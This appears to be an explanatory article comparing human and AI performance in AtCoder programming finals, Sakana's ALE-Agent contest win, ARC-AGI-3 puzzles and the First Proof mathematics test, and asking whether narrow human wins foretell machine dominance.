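Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho and once worked at OpenAI, narrowly beat OpenAI's model, which finished ahead of the other 11 finalists. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model. On an average test, he therefore got about 91% of the available points and the model about 83%.

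The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help for the full ten hours. According to The Deep View, it led for about seven hours before Dębiak passed it, and it retook the lead in the eighth. Dębiak submitted his final improvement with 46 minutes left. He said afterwards that being close to the model's score had pushed him to give everything.

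These accounts report when Dębiak overtook the model, but not what his program did better. AtCoder's contest page, *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), links to detailed standings but has no editorial, the explanation of good solutions that organisers often publish. Crediting his win to a particular kind of human insight would therefore be a guess.

Luck in the test data is unlikely to explain a lead of nearly 10% over 2,000 tests. But the contest had only one problem, and another might have suited the model better. Dębiak claimed only a temporary win for humanity, adding "for now!" to his announcement.

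### Sakana's agent wins an open contest

An AI system won a live AtCoder heuristic contest five months later. ALE-Agent, a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI, finished ahead of 804 people in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour online contest held on 14 December 2025.

Contestants had to plan 500 steps of production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. The hard part was deciding early which machines to invest in. AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the heuristic contests, explained that small changes to a finished plan rarely fix a poor early choice.

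ALE-Agent's program first built a plan with a greedy method, which chooses the option that looks best at each step. This method tends to undervalue a machine that produces nothing until other machines are running, so the agent gave idle machines a value in advance, which it called virtual power.

The program then improved the plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It also accepts some harmful changes, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck with a plan that no small change can improve. ALE-Agent's version could rebuild large parts of the plan at once, which let it switch to different machines late in the process. According to Sakana AI, these large changes contributed significantly to the final score.

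The human runner-up, yosupo, also came up with the idea of using large changes to escape poor plans, and used it in the same four hours, so Sakana AI goes too far in presenting the win as proof that AI can make original scientific discoveries. The agent did exceed the organisers' expectations, though. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had thought it would be difficult for language models. After reading the agent's logs, he concluded that people were still better at the greedy part and that the agent had won through a huge amount of trial and error.

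ALE-Agent called two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute. No person can write and test programs at that rate. The run cost about $1,300, including roughly $1,000 in model fees, which is not much for a company that needs a better production plan.

The agent usually performed worse than this win suggests. Seven months earlier, it had placed 21st in a contest with 1,000 people, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Even after the win, its rating over all its contests corresponded to 66th place among AtCoder's active users. It also faced a different field from the one at the World Tour Finals. Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*, calls the 804 opponents professional programmers, but Sakana AI says only that such contests include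 experts from industry.

### OpenAI wins both finals in July 2026

OpenAI's system easily won the 2026 heuristic final, which ran over two days. According to Understanding AI, the organisers had picked a problem designed to help people. The contest's length should also have helped the human finalists if other AI systems resembled ALE-Agent, which Iwata said did especially well in short contests. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the score of OpenAI's system, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

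The algorithmic final came the next day and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 8,300 points in total. OpenAI's system solved all of them. The runner-up, a contestant called tour1st, scored 4,300, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports. Nobody but OpenAI's system solved problems C or E, so the runner-up's score can only have come from A, B and D:

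| Problem | Points | OpenAI's system | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | solved in under an hour | solved |
| B | 900 | solved in under an hour | solved |
| C | 1,500 | solved in under an hour | not solved |
| D | 2,500 | solved after about three hours | solved |
| E | 2,500 | solved after D | not solved |

The difference between the system and the best human was two problems out of five, although the scores make the system look almost twice as good. Problem D was hard for both sides. Two hours into the final, the system had made several failed attempts at D and E, and no human had solved more than one problem. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything within an hour.

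Dębiak pointed to how the AI eventually solved problem D. He thought AI had moved past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was helpless. The rules also penalized wrong submissions only lightly. Each one added five minutes to a contestant's time, but time was used only to break ties.

OpenAI's systems had already caught up with people in other algorithmic contests. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, they rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems, which would have put it first. Minaiev said that OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems in the 2026 AtCoder final six months earlier.

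### The sponsor and its computers

OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years. AtCoder (2025) named the company as both a sponsor and the developer of the AI in a "Humans vs AI" match. The sponsorship is a reason to check the conditions, but OpenAI had little opportunity to influence the score because AtCoder supplied the problems and software judged the answers. In 2026 AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and finished first.

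OpenAI could choose where to compete. It did not enter the algorithmic division in 2025, so it has no recorded loss there.

The computing power behind OpenAI's results is mostly unknown. OpenAI did not say which model it used in 2025. For 2026, Minaiev described a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness that let it use more computation on a problem during the contest. He said it had no internet access but did not say how much computation it used. If the system made thousands of attempts in parallel, as ALE-Agent had, it was closer to a large team than to a single contestant.

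The overnight pause in submissions at the heuristic final may have given the machine another advantage. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) allowed no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. A system that kept computing during those ten hours would have gained a lot of time on anyone who slept.

Because of this, the results can't show how much of the improvement since 2025 came from a better model and how much from more computation. This doesn't make the human finalists the better programmers under contest conditions.

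### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

In early 2026, people also had a large lead on ARC-AGI-3, a new set of puzzles from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the grid puzzles that the Tiny Recursive Model attempted. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens.

According to ARC Prize, people can solve all of the games, though not necessarily that every person can solve every game. When the set came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context. Context is the material available to the model when it chooses an action.

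Context matters in these games because the player learns the rules from its own earlier actions. Suppose a model's 20th action shows that a blue tile opens a door. A hundred actions later, the record of the game has become too long, and the harness deletes the oldest part. When the model reaches another door, it no longer has the information about the tile. If the harness had the model summarise what it had learned before the deletion, the same model would still have that information.

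Of the two September scores, the 62.7% from the standard harness is better for comparing models, because the harness treats every company's model the same way. The 99.9% is closer to what a user could get from Astra if OpenAI set up the software around it. People were still well ahead of the 62.7% score, but they had no lead over the 99.9%.

A special harness is not necessarily unfair to the human side. A person who plays such a game remembers the blue tile and could write it down, so a harness that helps the model keep notes gives it an ability the person already has. But a harness that lists the goals that typically occur in the games would give the model part of the answer.

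The choice of software also affects comparisons over time. The models of March 2026 might have scored much more than 0.50% with software built around their weaknesses, in which case part of the human lead came from a flaw in the set-up. But Astra's score on the standard harness is too high for software to explain the whole change. The models probably improved enough to erase most of a very large human lead within six months.

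### Where people were still ahead

Human wins on even terms against the strongest AI systems are hard to find in the second half of 2026. Shin Jin-seo's Go match in July doesn't qualify, because he started with two extra stones.

The nearest example is First Proof, a set of mathematical problems that the AI models had not seen before. In June 2026 the best model scored 6 out of 10. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that AI systems still fell short of top human expertise.

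Research mathematics lacks the quick feedback that helped machines at AtCoder. A contestant there can run a program on test data and see at once whether its score has improved. A half-finished proof has no such score, and an argument that looks convincing may contain an error that only a specialist notices. Trial and error is much less useful when checking each trial takes a lot of work. Humans may not keep this advantage, because software can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language.

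First Proof also did not have people and machines compete side by side under one time limit. If the setters chose problems they had already solved, the human side had a perfect score before the test began. Mathematicians from other fields might have scored less than 6, especially if given only as much time as a model takes. The result is good evidence that experts could solve problems that the models of June could not, but it is weak evidence about how a typical mathematician compares with a model and no evidence about models released later.

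### Does a human win mean that machines will soon take over?

Understanding AI wrote that the 2026 finals were probably the last time people had a realistic chance of beating the best AI in a programming contest. Together with Dębiak's win a year earlier, this suggests that when a person narrowly beats a leading AI system today, machines will generally dominate that contest soon afterwards.

A plausible explanation for the rule is that a system that improves quickly can go from the level of the hundredth-best human contestant to that of the best in months, even if the two are far apart in the standings. By the time only one of twelve finalists could beat OpenAI's model, the model was already very close to the best human's level. ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme case because the machines there started near zero.

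Short intervals between a human win and a machine win are not new, however. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in February 1996 and lost to it 15 months later. Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in March 2016, and 14 months later Ke Jie lost all three games to it. The interval at AtCoder was similar, at 12 months.

The answer also depends on what counts as taking over. In chess, people still won occasional games against leading engines until 2005, more than eight years after Kasparov's defeat. In Go, an amateur was beating a superhuman program years after Ke Jie's match. OpenAI's 2026 wins were much clearer than Deep Blue's one-point win, but they came from one event with one heuristic problem and five algorithmic ones.

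A more basic objection is that famous reversals are a selected sample. Suppose people lead in 20 contests today, and machines overtake them within a year in five, after four years in another five, and after more than ten years in the other ten. A list of reversals made after two years would include only the first five. The list would be accurate, but because it leaves out the contests where people still lead, it would suggest that human leads last for months, when half of them last more than a decade.

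The choice of contests adds to the problem. Companies tend to enter when they expect to do well, and a win gets more attention than 21st place. Contests with automatic scoring are also easy to organise, and a system can learn fastest from its own attempts in them. Tasks that are slow or expensive to judge rarely become public matches, so humans seldom lose a lead in them through a widely reported defeat.

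The objection applies less to the AtCoder finals than to a list of anecdotes. AtCoder announced the 2025 match in advance, OpenAI's loss was as public as its later wins, and the event took place again a year later. ALE-Agent's results, including the poor ones, are on its public AtCoder account. These cases are good evidence that a narrow human lead in an automatically scored programming contest was short-lived in 2025. They are much weaker evidence about research mathematics, where the models of June 2026 still failed four out of ten problems.

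Testing the general rule would require a list of human leads made before anyone knows how they end. The list would need to include contests that no AI company has entered and record, for each lead, when a machine first won and when people last won.
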